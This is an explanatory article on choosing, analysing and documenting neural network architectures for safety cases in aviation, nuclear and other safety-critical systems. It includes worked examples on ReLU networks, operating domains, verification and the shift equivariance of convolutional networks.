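# Choosing and documenting neural network architectures for safety-critical systems

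## Neural network architecture and its place in a safety case

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the pixel values of a camera image into the position of a runway. Its architecture is the arrangement of its layers, activation functions and connections. Developers choose the architecture before training, which then sets the network's numerical values. Companies want to use such networks in aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear plants, where a wrong output can injure people. Safety engineers commonly advise them to choose an architecture whose behaviour they can analyse, match it to the data, and record it exactly. The value of this advice depends on how a network computes and on what evidence, besides the architecture, supports the argument that the product is safe.

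### How a network computes

The basic operation is a weighted sum. A unit (or neuron) takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. A layer is a group of units that work on the same inputs, each with weights and a bias of its own. In matrix notation the layer computes

z = Wx + b

where x is the list of inputs, each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights, and b holds the biases. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units therefore has a million weights and a thousand biases.

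The layer then applies an activation function, a fixed non-linear rule, to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without activation functions, a hundred layers could represent only functions that a single layer could also represent, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

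In the simplest networks, the layers run in sequence, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Many networks add other connections. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). A recurrent connection carries a value from one time step to the next. With a second weight matrix U, the layer computes h(t) = ReLU(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) + b), so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Convolution and attention, which suit images and text, arrange the sums in other ways.

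In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a neural network as a computational graph whose nodes and edges fix the order of the operations. A graph is more exact than a bare list of layers, which does not show where a skip connection starts and ends.

A very small network is enough to show most of this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, a hidden layer of two units, and one output:

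h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

If x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.4, the two hidden sums are 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and the output is 0.8.

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Activation | Value at (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, −1 | 0 | ReLU | 0.5 |
| h2 | 1, 1 | −1 | ReLU | 0.3 |
| y | 1, 1 | 0 | none | 0.8 |

At (0.2, 0.6), the hidden sums are −0.4 and −0.2. ReLU replaces both with zero, so the output is 0. Without ReLU, the network would reduce to y = 2x1 − 1, a linear function that does not depend on x2.

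### What the developer chooses and what training sets

The example's six weights and three biases make nine parameters. Two of the biases are zero, but they still count because training could have given them any value. The architecture is what remains without the nine values: two inputs, two ReLU units that each take both inputs, and one output unit with no activation function.

An architecture defines a family of functions, and the parameters select one of them. For example, changing the parameters so that the second hidden unit computes ReLU(x2 − x1) makes the network output the absolute difference between x1 and x2, which at (0.9, 0.4) is 0.5 instead of the previous 0.8.

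In supervised learning, the kind that EASA treats most fully, a training algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a cost function, and adjusts the network's parameters (its weights and biases) to reduce it. Hyperparameters are the choices that a developer or a search procedure makes around this process. EASA's glossary counts both the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of hidden layers as hyperparameters. The number of layers is also part of the architecture, whereas the learning rate affects the result but is not part of the finished network.

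EASA's 2024 guidance covers only networks whose parameters developers freeze before approval. A frozen network is a fixed formula, so on the same software and hardware, the example should give 0.8 at (0.9, 0.4) every time. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for a frozen network. Chance affects training, where random starting values can lead the same architecture and data to different parameters. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, also insist in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Their concern is that the logic behind the outputs comes from correlations in data and not from requirements that a person wrote.

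### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For conventional aircraft software, engineers write down what the software shall do, programmers write code to do it, and reviewers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and to the tests that exercise those lines. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe where a neural network breaks this chain of evidence, and the small example is enough to reproduce two of these breaks.

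Traceability is the first thing to fail. Suppose a requirement states that y must be 1 whenever x1 is 1. The example network meets it because h1 is then 1 − x2 and h2 is x2, which add up to 1. But no line of code or single weight implements the requirement. The network meets it only because the contributions of x2 cancel, and a reviewer needs all nine numbers to see that. Checking nine numbers takes a minute, but it is hopeless to search a million for the weight that makes an aircraft's camera system recognise a runway.

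Test coverage also fails for neural networks. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may contain a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Branch coverage, a stricter measure, does little better. If a programmer writes ReLU as an if-statement, the inputs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6) together take both branches at both hidden units. If training had mistakenly produced h2 = ReLU(x1 − 1.5x2), the network would still give the correct outputs, 0.8 and 0, on these two tests, and the tests would still cover every branch. But at (1, 1) the network would output 0 instead of the required 1.

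More tests would have caught that fault, but larger inputs have far too many possible values to test them all. A grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different values. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) hold in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of their safety, and that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The example is an exception because anyone can check it completely on paper. Much of the interest in architecture comes from the hope of making more systems completely checkable.

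Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that developers struggle to show acceptable performance on data unlike the training data, and that moving a network from the powerful computers used for training to small embedded ones can introduce subtle discrepancies. Adler, Akram and colleagues had already noted in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) that familiar practices such as restrictions on the programming language and code inspection do not transfer easily to neural networks, and that no agreed set of good practices had replaced them. Aviation still lacks an agreed set, as EUROCAE's machine-learning standard, ED-324, remains a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

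EASA keeps a requirements-based approach for the system as a whole, but below that level much of the burden of assurance moves to the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from requirements-driven to data-driven development. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) tells aviation authorities that they cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. An architecture alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, and confidence has to come from the data, analysis of the trained network, tests, and the equipment around the network.

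### The safety case and the operating domain

A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many regulators require one. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes the general form as a claim about a property of the system, supported by arguments and evidence. The claim covers only a given application in a given domain.

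In a small aviation project, Collins Aerospace built an advisory function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. The company and the US Federal Aviation Administration chose it as a low-criticality trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the opening white paper gave an overview of the network's architecture and described its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results against the requirements. The architecture overview was only one part of this evidence and would not have persuaded anyone without the rest. The company and the regulator then agreed on a method of compliance.

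The "conditions in which it would operate" are the operating domain, the stated range of conditions and inputs in which the network must work. For the example network, this is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. The engineer has to define this boundary because the formula also accepts inputs outside it. At (1.4, 0.2), for example, it gives 1.8 without any sign that something is wrong.

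The domain takes more work to define for real equipment. EASA asks for the operating parameters, their ranges and distributions, and the dependencies between them, since the allowed range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. If the two inputs in the example came from sensors for which x2 can never exceed x1, half the square would fall outside the domain. EASA also defines domains at two levels. The "operational domain" belongs to the whole system and covers conditions such as weather and geography, while the "operational design domain" belongs to the AI component and adds finer detail, such as camera contrast or the blur caused by vibration. Werner and colleagues warn that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, which is the level EASA calls the operational domain. A safety case that uses the term as another industry defines it can easily describe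 the wrong domain.

Characterisation means establishing, by proof, analysis or test, how a network behaves over a stated set of inputs. The example allows a one-line proof: ReLU never gives a negative number and the output only adds two such numbers together, so y is never negative, whatever the inputs. A test gives a different kind of characterisation, for instance an error rate on 10,000 recorded images. In both cases the set of inputs is half of the statement. An error rate says little about safety until the reader knows which images the testers used and whether they resemble those in service. (EASA uses "characterisation" for an earlier step as well, the description of an application's users and tasks.)

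### The network's architecture and the system's architecture

Engineers use "architecture" to mean either a neural network's internal structure, such as its layers and activation functions, or the way an AI component interacts with the wider system. Advice about one is easy to misread as advice about the other. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use the second meaning in their paper's section on "AI architecture", which covers the AI's boundaries, the monitoring around it and its division into modules. They suggest, for example, that conventional equipment could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, engineers can rely on the surrounding system instead of the AI itself.

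The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes a computation from the "autonomy architecture" that builds computations into a product. In its medical example, the computation classifies an image as benign or malignant, and the autonomy architecture checks the integrity of the supplied image and uses several classifiers. Developers work on the computation mostly to prevent faults, and on the surrounding architecture mostly to tolerate them.

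EASA makes the separation most explicitly. Between the system and the machine-learning model it places an "AI/ML constituent", which consists of the hardware or software item that contains the model together with the conventional processing before and after it. Applicants have to describe the architecture of the constituent and, as a separate step, the architecture of the model. EASA adds a footnote to say that these are different things. (In June 2026 EASA opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to further techniques and to more autonomous systems.)

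From here on, "architecture" by itself means the layers, activation functions and connections of the neural network. "System architecture" means the arrangement of the whole product around the network, including sensors, monitors and backup functions.

Adler and colleagues describe two ways to gain assurance for a system that contains a neural network. Engineers can build a conventional supervisor alongside the network, which takes the network off the safety-critical path, or they can harden the network itself until it is fit to stay on that path. The two approaches are partial substitutes in a safety case. A supervisor may intervene when nothing is wrong and so reduce the performance that justified using the network. The choice of architecture matters most for hardening. Adler and colleagues found 54 hardening methods in the research literature, and a few of them alter the architecture directly,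 for instance by adding a normalisation layer to dampen faulty values or by replacing a curved activation function with one made of straight segments, which is easier to verify.

The network's surroundings also determine how much a failure matters, sometimes indirectly. The nuclear regulators describe a hypothetical AI system that only analyses maintenance data for a power station's turbines and recommends which jobs to drop. The system controls nothing, but if it recommends too little maintenance, the turbines may trip more often. Each trip may shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems then have to act more often than they should, a hazard that inspecting the network's layers would not reveal.

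Engineers have combined both kinds of design in collision avoidance. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. Neural networks can compress the data, but Werner and colleagues explain that the compression loses some information. Researchers therefore proposed a hybrid arrangement, the Safety Net, which still saves memory by using a network for compression but relies on the system architecture to ensure that the compressed data are correct.

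The same division applies to the small example. Suppose that any output above 0.7 would be dangerous. Adding separate conventional software to cap y at 0.7 changes the system architecture but not the network, and the usual software standards apply in full to the cap. A developer could instead build the cap into the network as an extra operation after the output unit. The product would then compute the same function, but the network architecture would have changed, so assessors would need a different description and would have to analyse a different network.

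## What makes an architecture well understood

Several bodies advise engineers to prefer established AI technology, but they apply the idea to different things. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) wants to encourage "proven AI design patterns and components" because they simplify development and could make risks easier to manage. This recommendation follows a remark about general-purpose models that an open-source community has already trained and tested, so it seems to cover trained networks as well as designs. In *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the word "mature" to problems. It counts image recognition as mature because ready solutions exist, such as the pre-trained network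 AlexNet, but developers who want to predict the remaining life of plant equipment have to build the technical basis themselves.

A report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines maturity as how error-free a technology is "in a particular application context" (identical Indian edition: Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). An architecture can be established in one of these senses and new in another.

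### Simplicity and predictability

The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC take from engineering standards the principle that technology should be "as simple as possible", so that engineers can analyse and understand the ways it can fail and keep unknown types of failure to a minimum. They apply this principle to the whole product and do not use it to rank neural networks. They conclude that AI may be the wrong choice if it complicates a straightforward system, and that very simple equipment alongside an AI component can stop the component's unknown failures from causing harm.

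Other benefits can also outweigh the principle. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material. An AI system that takes over this work might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the operators. When two networks both meet the requirements, the principle favours the one whose failures engineers can analyse more completely, which is usually the smaller one.

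The IET describes the ideal safety technology as one that is "fully predictable under all conditions" and fails safe. The IET accepts that requiring this would rule out air travel and computer-based medical devices, so conventional standards call for reduced complexity instead. Machine learning makes prediction harder because a system's behaviour comes from its training data, including any ambiguities in that data. Engineers also tend to use AI in environments too varied for anyone to define the right behaviour in every case. The IET remarks that if they could define it, they should arguably write conventional software instead.

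A frozen network is predictable in the sense that it gives the same output for the same input, but the IET also wants engineers to know beforehand what that output will be. The choice of architecture can help a lot with this repeatability, but rather less with knowing the output in advance.

### Five tests

"Well understood" becomes easier to use if it is split into five tests:

- Known mathematics: engineers can prove properties that hold for every network with this architecture.
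- Tool support: analysis programs accept all of its layers.
- Failure record: its typical failures are on record.
- Exact implementation: the product's hardware can compute it exactly and in a predictable time.
- Competent assessors: people outside the development team know enough to judge it.

Networks made of weighted sums and ReLU units do well on known mathematics because they are piecewise linear. In the earlier example network, the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 divide the square of inputs into four triangles. The output is 2x1 − 1 where both hidden units are positive, x1 − x2 where only h1 is, x1 + x2 − 1 where only h2 is, and 0 where neither is. Training can move the two lines, but it can never create a fifth region. In general, one hidden layer of n ReLU units with d inputs gives at most

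C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For 100 units and 5 inputs, the limit is about 79 million, which a computer can check one by one. For 100 units and 100 inputs it is 2 to the power of 100, or about 10^30, which is far too many. The mathematics is equally well known in both cases, so knowing it does not guarantee that anyone can work out what a particular network will do.

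Verification tools support specific operations, so one unusual layer can leave an otherwise ordinary network unsupported. These tools try to prove a property for every input in a set, using methods such as the satisfiability modulo theories and mixed-integer linear programming that Grese and Pasareanu describe in *Verification of the learned model*. ReLU suits these methods because each unit has only two linear cases. Even when a tool supports every layer, it may take too long to finish.

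A record of past failures gives hazard analysis a starting point. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) lists some typical errors of machine learning: over-fitting (learning the training examples instead of the general pattern), data leakage (giving the network information it should not have), too few examples of rare events, and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong output). It adds that methods for detecting and correcting these errors are less clear. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that vision models can also be surprisingly sensitive to irrelevant features.

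Most of these errors come from data or training and can affect almost any architecture. A record of errors specific to one architecture is more useful for choosing between designs. For example, simple recurrent networks tend to lose information from many time steps back, so engineers know to test them on long sequences.

Implementing a network exactly is hard because several programs process it after training, before it runs on the product's chip, and each can change the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. This is one way that algorithms with no random steps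 can still give non-deterministic results, a problem the SCSC warns of. A frozen network is therefore exactly repeatable only if the implementation also fixes the order of operations.

Timing also matters. The example network performs the same operations for every input, but a network that generates text piece by piece runs until it produces a stop marker, so its running time varies.

Conventional software engineering helps most with implementation. The Bureau of Indian Standards puts the C++ libraries beneath a neural network in Class I, which covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. The deep-learning model itself more likely falls into Class II, which needs additional methods, or Class III, for which nobody knew adequate methods when the Bureau's report came out. These classes only roughly indicate how well a technology is understood,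 because they depend solely on compliance with functional safety standards. Opinions differ on that criterion, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* by KAN, a German commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

Finally, the assessors have to be competent. The IET asks for knowledge of security, AI, functional safety and the operating environment, and for checks that each person has the competence their role requires. It adds that AI specialists and safety engineers have rarely had experience of each other's field. The same architecture may therefore count as well understood at one authority but not at another. Even competent assessors cannot judge layers that the supplier refuses to disclose, and Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson note in *Sufficiency of the learning process* that companies often treat hyperparameters as confidential.

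### Terms that mean something else

Simplicity usually helps with all five tests. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes earlier work in which researchers built a convincing safety argument for a simple function that used a simple learning method. They could determine the relevant properties of both the model and its environment with high certainty, so the model's simplicity only partly explains their success.

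But a simple network can still be hard to predict. Take a recurrent network with two ReLU units that repeatedly computes

x(t+1) = 2 ReLU(x(t)) − 4 ReLU(x(t) − 0.5)

from a starting value between 0 and 1. If two copies start one millionth apart, the gap doubles at every step while both values are on the same side of 0.5. After about twenty steps, the two outputs no longer have any useful relation. Mathematicians understand this function very well, and part of what they know is that small measurement errors make long-range prediction impossible.

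A network is interpretable if people can explain its outputs. Ashmore and colleagues define interpretability as a model's ability to produce material that supports the analysis of its output, and they list it separately from robustness and reusability. An engineer might prove that an output never exceeds a limit without being able to explain any single output. Explanations of individual outputs are also not a proof. The SCSC warns against extrapolating from even a large number of explained cases, because many learned algorithms are non-linear.

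Wide use of an architecture builds a record of its failures, but it also helps attackers. Adversarial examples often work on several architectures, and the Bureau of Indian Standards considers attacks more likely because many well-known architectures and pre-trained models are publicly available. It also warns that people may become less alert to the risks of a mature technology, and recommends continued monitoring with data from the field. A developer's familiarity with an architecture is even weaker evidence than its popularity, and the SCSC does not accept familiarity as the sole basis for choosing an algorithm.

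IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, applies the term "proven in use" to a specific configuration of a component whose operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10^−8 per hour, engineers need about 300 million hours without a failure. That is 34,000 years for one unit, or almost three and a half years for 10,000 units running continuously. This calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, so the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. According to the IET, functional safety standards require rates in the range of 10^−5 to 10^−9 dangerous failures per hour, depending on the safety function.

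Retraining changes a network's configuration, so operating hours from before the retraining no longer count without further argument. An architecture has no operating history of its own, because only trained networks operate. The IET's "proven" design patterns are therefore proven in a looser sense than IEC 61508 requires.

### Five difficult cases

The verdicts below are rough judgements, and a particular product could do better or worse.

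| Case | Known mathematics | Tool support | Failure record | Exact implementation | Competent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected ReLU network | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Likely |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Yes, but proofs are often too slow | Yes | With care | Likely |
| Transformer | Partly | Partly | Partly | With care | Fewer |
| Design found by automated search | Depends on allowed operations | Depends on allowed operations | No | Depends on allowed operations | Partly |
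| Known architecture on a new task | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, on the same hardware | Need to know the new task |

In a fully connected network, every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer. A small network of this kind with few inputs comes closest to passing all five tests, and engineers may be able to check each of its linear regions. However, the SCSC notes that low-complexity methods may be easier to explain but unable to reach the required performance. None of the five tests measures performance, so a network that passes them all can still be a poor choice.

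ResNet-50 is an image-recognition network with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2015, and engineers have studied it for more than a decade. Apart from the final step, which converts scores into probabilities, the trained network is piecewise linear, so its mathematics is familiar, but it has far too many linear regions to check each one.

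ResNet-50 is still easy to fool. Imperceptible changes to an image can make such networks give a completely different answer, and researchers have achieved similar effects by putting stickers on real objects. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes several defences, but reports that two of them, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have failed in some scenarios. It adds that hardware faults or ordinary noise may also shift the output noticeably, so the weakness matters even where nobody would attack the system. ResNet-50 passes the failure-record test because engineers know how it fails, even though they cannot reliably prevent those failures.

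The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most large language models. Its attention operation replaces each value with a weighted average of the values at all positions, and the values themselves determine the weights. Suppose three positions hold the numbers a, t and −t, and all the learned weights are 1. The first position's new value is then

(a·e^(a·a) + t·e^(a·t) − t·e^(−a·t)) / (e^(a·a) + e^(a·t) + e^(−a·t))

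Consider self-attention over three numbers, a, t and −t, used directly as queries, keys and values. Near a = 0, the output for a changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as a, which is the same rate when t is 1 but 67 times as fast when t is 10. Attention therefore has no fixed limit on its sensitivity unless something restricts its inputs. Transformers usually restrict them by rescaling them before attention, but an analyst has to include that step. The exponentials and products of inputs are also harder than ReLU to analyze with tools designed for linear formulas.

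Researchers also study what happens inside trained transformers. The standard view is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers therefore trained networks called sparse autoencoders to represent the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few features. They extracted millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and many matched concepts that people recognise.

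Such features could help engineers trace failures and give assessors something concrete to inspect. But they improve interpretability more than the results of the five tests, since knowing what a feature represents does not limit what the network can output. The IAEA nevertheless treats most text processing as a mature problem because large language models can handle it. This is a reasonable judgement of the available solutions, but it should not reassure an assessor who needs to know how the solution fails.

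In automated architecture search, a program proposes an arrangement of layers, trains it, measures its performance on validation data, and uses the result to choose further candidates. Ashmore and colleagues describe hyperparameter tuning in general as a task that machine learning can do. Engineers can restrict the search to operations that their verification tools and hardware support, so even an unfamiliar design may work with both. A log of the search can also provide the structured comparison of settings that the SCSC expects, which is better evidence than a developer's preference.

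A new design found by automated search has no failure record of its own, and the search can exaggerate its performance. Suppose a program tries 1,000 designs that all have a true accuracy of 95%, and measures each on 1,000 images. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 results will typically be about 97% by luck. Engineers therefore need to test the selected design on data that the search never used.

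When a known architecture is used for a new task, its mathematics and tool support still apply, but much of the experience with it may not. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an operator who wants to reuse a fire-detecting vision system from an auxiliary building with no safety role in a safety-related equipment room. Conditions there may differ from those in the training data, so good results in the auxiliary building are limited evidence that the system will work in the equipment room.

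It also matters whether the developer reuses only the architecture or the trained parameters too. The IET describes transfer learning as copying parts of a trained network, adding one or more untrained layers, and training the result on data from the new task. This saves data and time, but the copied parts can carry over faults. The SCSC warns that a pre-trained model may contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave only in very specific circumstances, which ordinary tests are unlikely to find. It recommends obtaining pre-trained models only from trusted sources, through a distribution route that protects them from tampering.

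## Matching the architecture to images, sequences, text and tables

A well-understood architecture can still suit its data badly. Engineers usually choose a type of model based on the problem and the volume and structure of the training data, often drawing on personal experience, according to Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson in *Implementing requirements using ML*. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects stronger evidence, such as published results showing that the type of algorithm works on that kind of task, and probably a comparison of several algorithms on the task itself. ECSS, the European body for space standards, advises engineers in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) to start with the simplest model that could meet the requirements and to consider solutions without machine learning. If they need deep learning, it recommends starting from a published architecture.

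### Inductive bias

Training data never determine every prediction, because models that fit the data perfectly can still give different results for new inputs. Suppose a pump motor draws 5 amps at 20 °C and 7 amps at 30 °C, and an engineer wants to know the current at 24 °C. A straight line through the two measurements gives 5.8 amps. A decision tree, which divides the range at a threshold and gives one constant answer on each side, would split at 25 °C and give 5 amps.

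They disagree because they have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions a method makes, before it uses any data, about which patterns are likely. Architecture is one source of inductive bias. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss count data augmentation as another. With augmentation, developers train the network on randomly shifted and resized copies of the images so that it learns to ignore position and size.

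An inductive bias that fits the data reduces the number of examples the network needs, while a poor fit lowers accuracy. If the bias rules out the right function, more data cannot fix the problem.

### Images

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. For a 3×3 filter on a colour image, the sum at row i and column j is

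z(i, j) = b + Σ w(r, s, k) · x(i + r, j + s, k)

where r and s run over −1, 0 and 1, and k runs over the three colours. Each sum covers only neighbouring pixels, and the filter uses the same weights everywhere, which engineers call weight sharing. Both choices suit photographs, in which nearby pixels belong together and an edge looks much the same in any corner.

Weight sharing greatly reduces the number of parameters. The table compares two layers that take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values.

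| Layer | Parameters for each filter or unit | Total parameters | Numbers in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 filters of size 3×3×3 | 27 weights + 1 bias | 1,792 | 3,211,264 |
| 64 fully connected units | 150,528 weights + 1 bias | 9,633,856 | 64 |

The comparison understates the difference in parameters, because the fully connected layer produces only 64 numbers. It would need about 483 billion parameters to produce as many as the convolutional layer. Although the convolutional layer has fewer parameters, it needs about 87 million multiplications per image because it applies its filters at every pixel, whereas the 64 fully connected units need 9.6 million.

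Weight sharing also gives the layer a useful mathematical property. If T is the operation of shifting an image and f is the layer, then

f(Tx) = T f(x)

so shifting the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting the output. This is shift equivariance. For example, a filter that subtracts each number from the next turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 into 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. If the step moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, 0. The property fails near the edges of an image, where the filter runs out of real pixels.

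Shift invariance, f(Tx) = f(x), means that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. A network can achieve it by averaging an equivariant layer's output over all positions. Invariance is suitable for deciding whether an image contains a runway, but not for finding where the runway is, because averaging discards the location. Even equivariance can be unhelpful when position carries meaning, as on an instrument panel with twenty identical warning lamps, where a lamp's meaning depends entirely on its place.

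#### How downsampling breaks equivariance

After ten 3×3 convolutional layers, each output depends on a patch of only 21 by 21 pixels. Designers therefore shrink the image inside the network so that later filters cover more of the scene. They may move a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of two) or use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block.

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Zhang gives a short example of how shifting the input can change the output of max-pooling. Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the right and the last number wraps around to the front, the pairs become (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pooling then gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the alternating pattern is lost.

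Max-pooling first takes a sliding maximum, which is equivariant and turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then drops every second number, which breaks the equivariance. Zhang's remedy adds a blur between the two steps. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ, but by much less than before.

Exact equivariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total downsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss give this factor as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so equivariance holds for one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts. They also tested networks on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Moving the crop of an image by one pixel changed the most likely label in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network and the software package. Moving a shrunken image by one pixel on a black background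 changed the label in 11% to 29%. Augmentation did not prevent this, because the networks became invariant to shifts only for images that closely resembled the training set.

Blurring helps somewhat. With it, ResNet-50 gave the same prediction for two shifted copies of an image 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers improved agreement by only 0.6 points. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) goes further by using a layer that selects which pixels to keep based on the image's content instead of fixed positions. This gives perfect invariance, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other.

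When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters, whereas a circular shift moves the lost column to the opposite edge. Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts in *Lost in Translation* (2024), including on a network designed to be immune to circular ones. For about 11% of images, some one-pixel shift changed that network's internal representation enough to make a different image the closest match, although the predicted class changed for fewer than 3%. Changes in the representation matter when other software uses it directly, even if the predicted class stays the same.

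Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and uses a fixed scoring rule to select a crop of each image. If the rule selects the same crop before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels. This reduced the share of images whose prediction a one-pixel shift could change to about 5%, but lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

Newer designs have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a vision transformer (a design explained below) and raised its consistency under random half-pixel circular shifts from 89.8% to 99.4%. Its accuracy barely changed, but it needed more computation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that even with averaging over all positions, a network's accuracy peaked at shifts that matched its pooling stride. A safety case should therefore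 not treat the fact that a network is convolutional as evidence that small movements are harmless. Engineers have to test the trained network with the kind of shifts that the real camera produces.

#### Convolution or attention

The main alternative to convolution for images is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into patches and applies attention across all of them. The patches are often 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches for a 224 by 224 image. Attention does not inherently favour nearby patches, so the network has to learn from data much of what convolution builds in.

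The early results matched this reasoning. The review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) recounts that the convolutional ResNet did better on small pre-training sets and that the transformer overtook it as the set grew. A summary in *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports that hybrids of convolution and attention were ahead on smaller sets but not on larger ones, and that the transformer was still improving at 300 million images.

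Part of the transformer's advantage came from sources other than attention, however. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised an ordinary convolutional network step by step, without adding attention, and the resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested the claim about scale directly in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They pre-trained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a collection of about four billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

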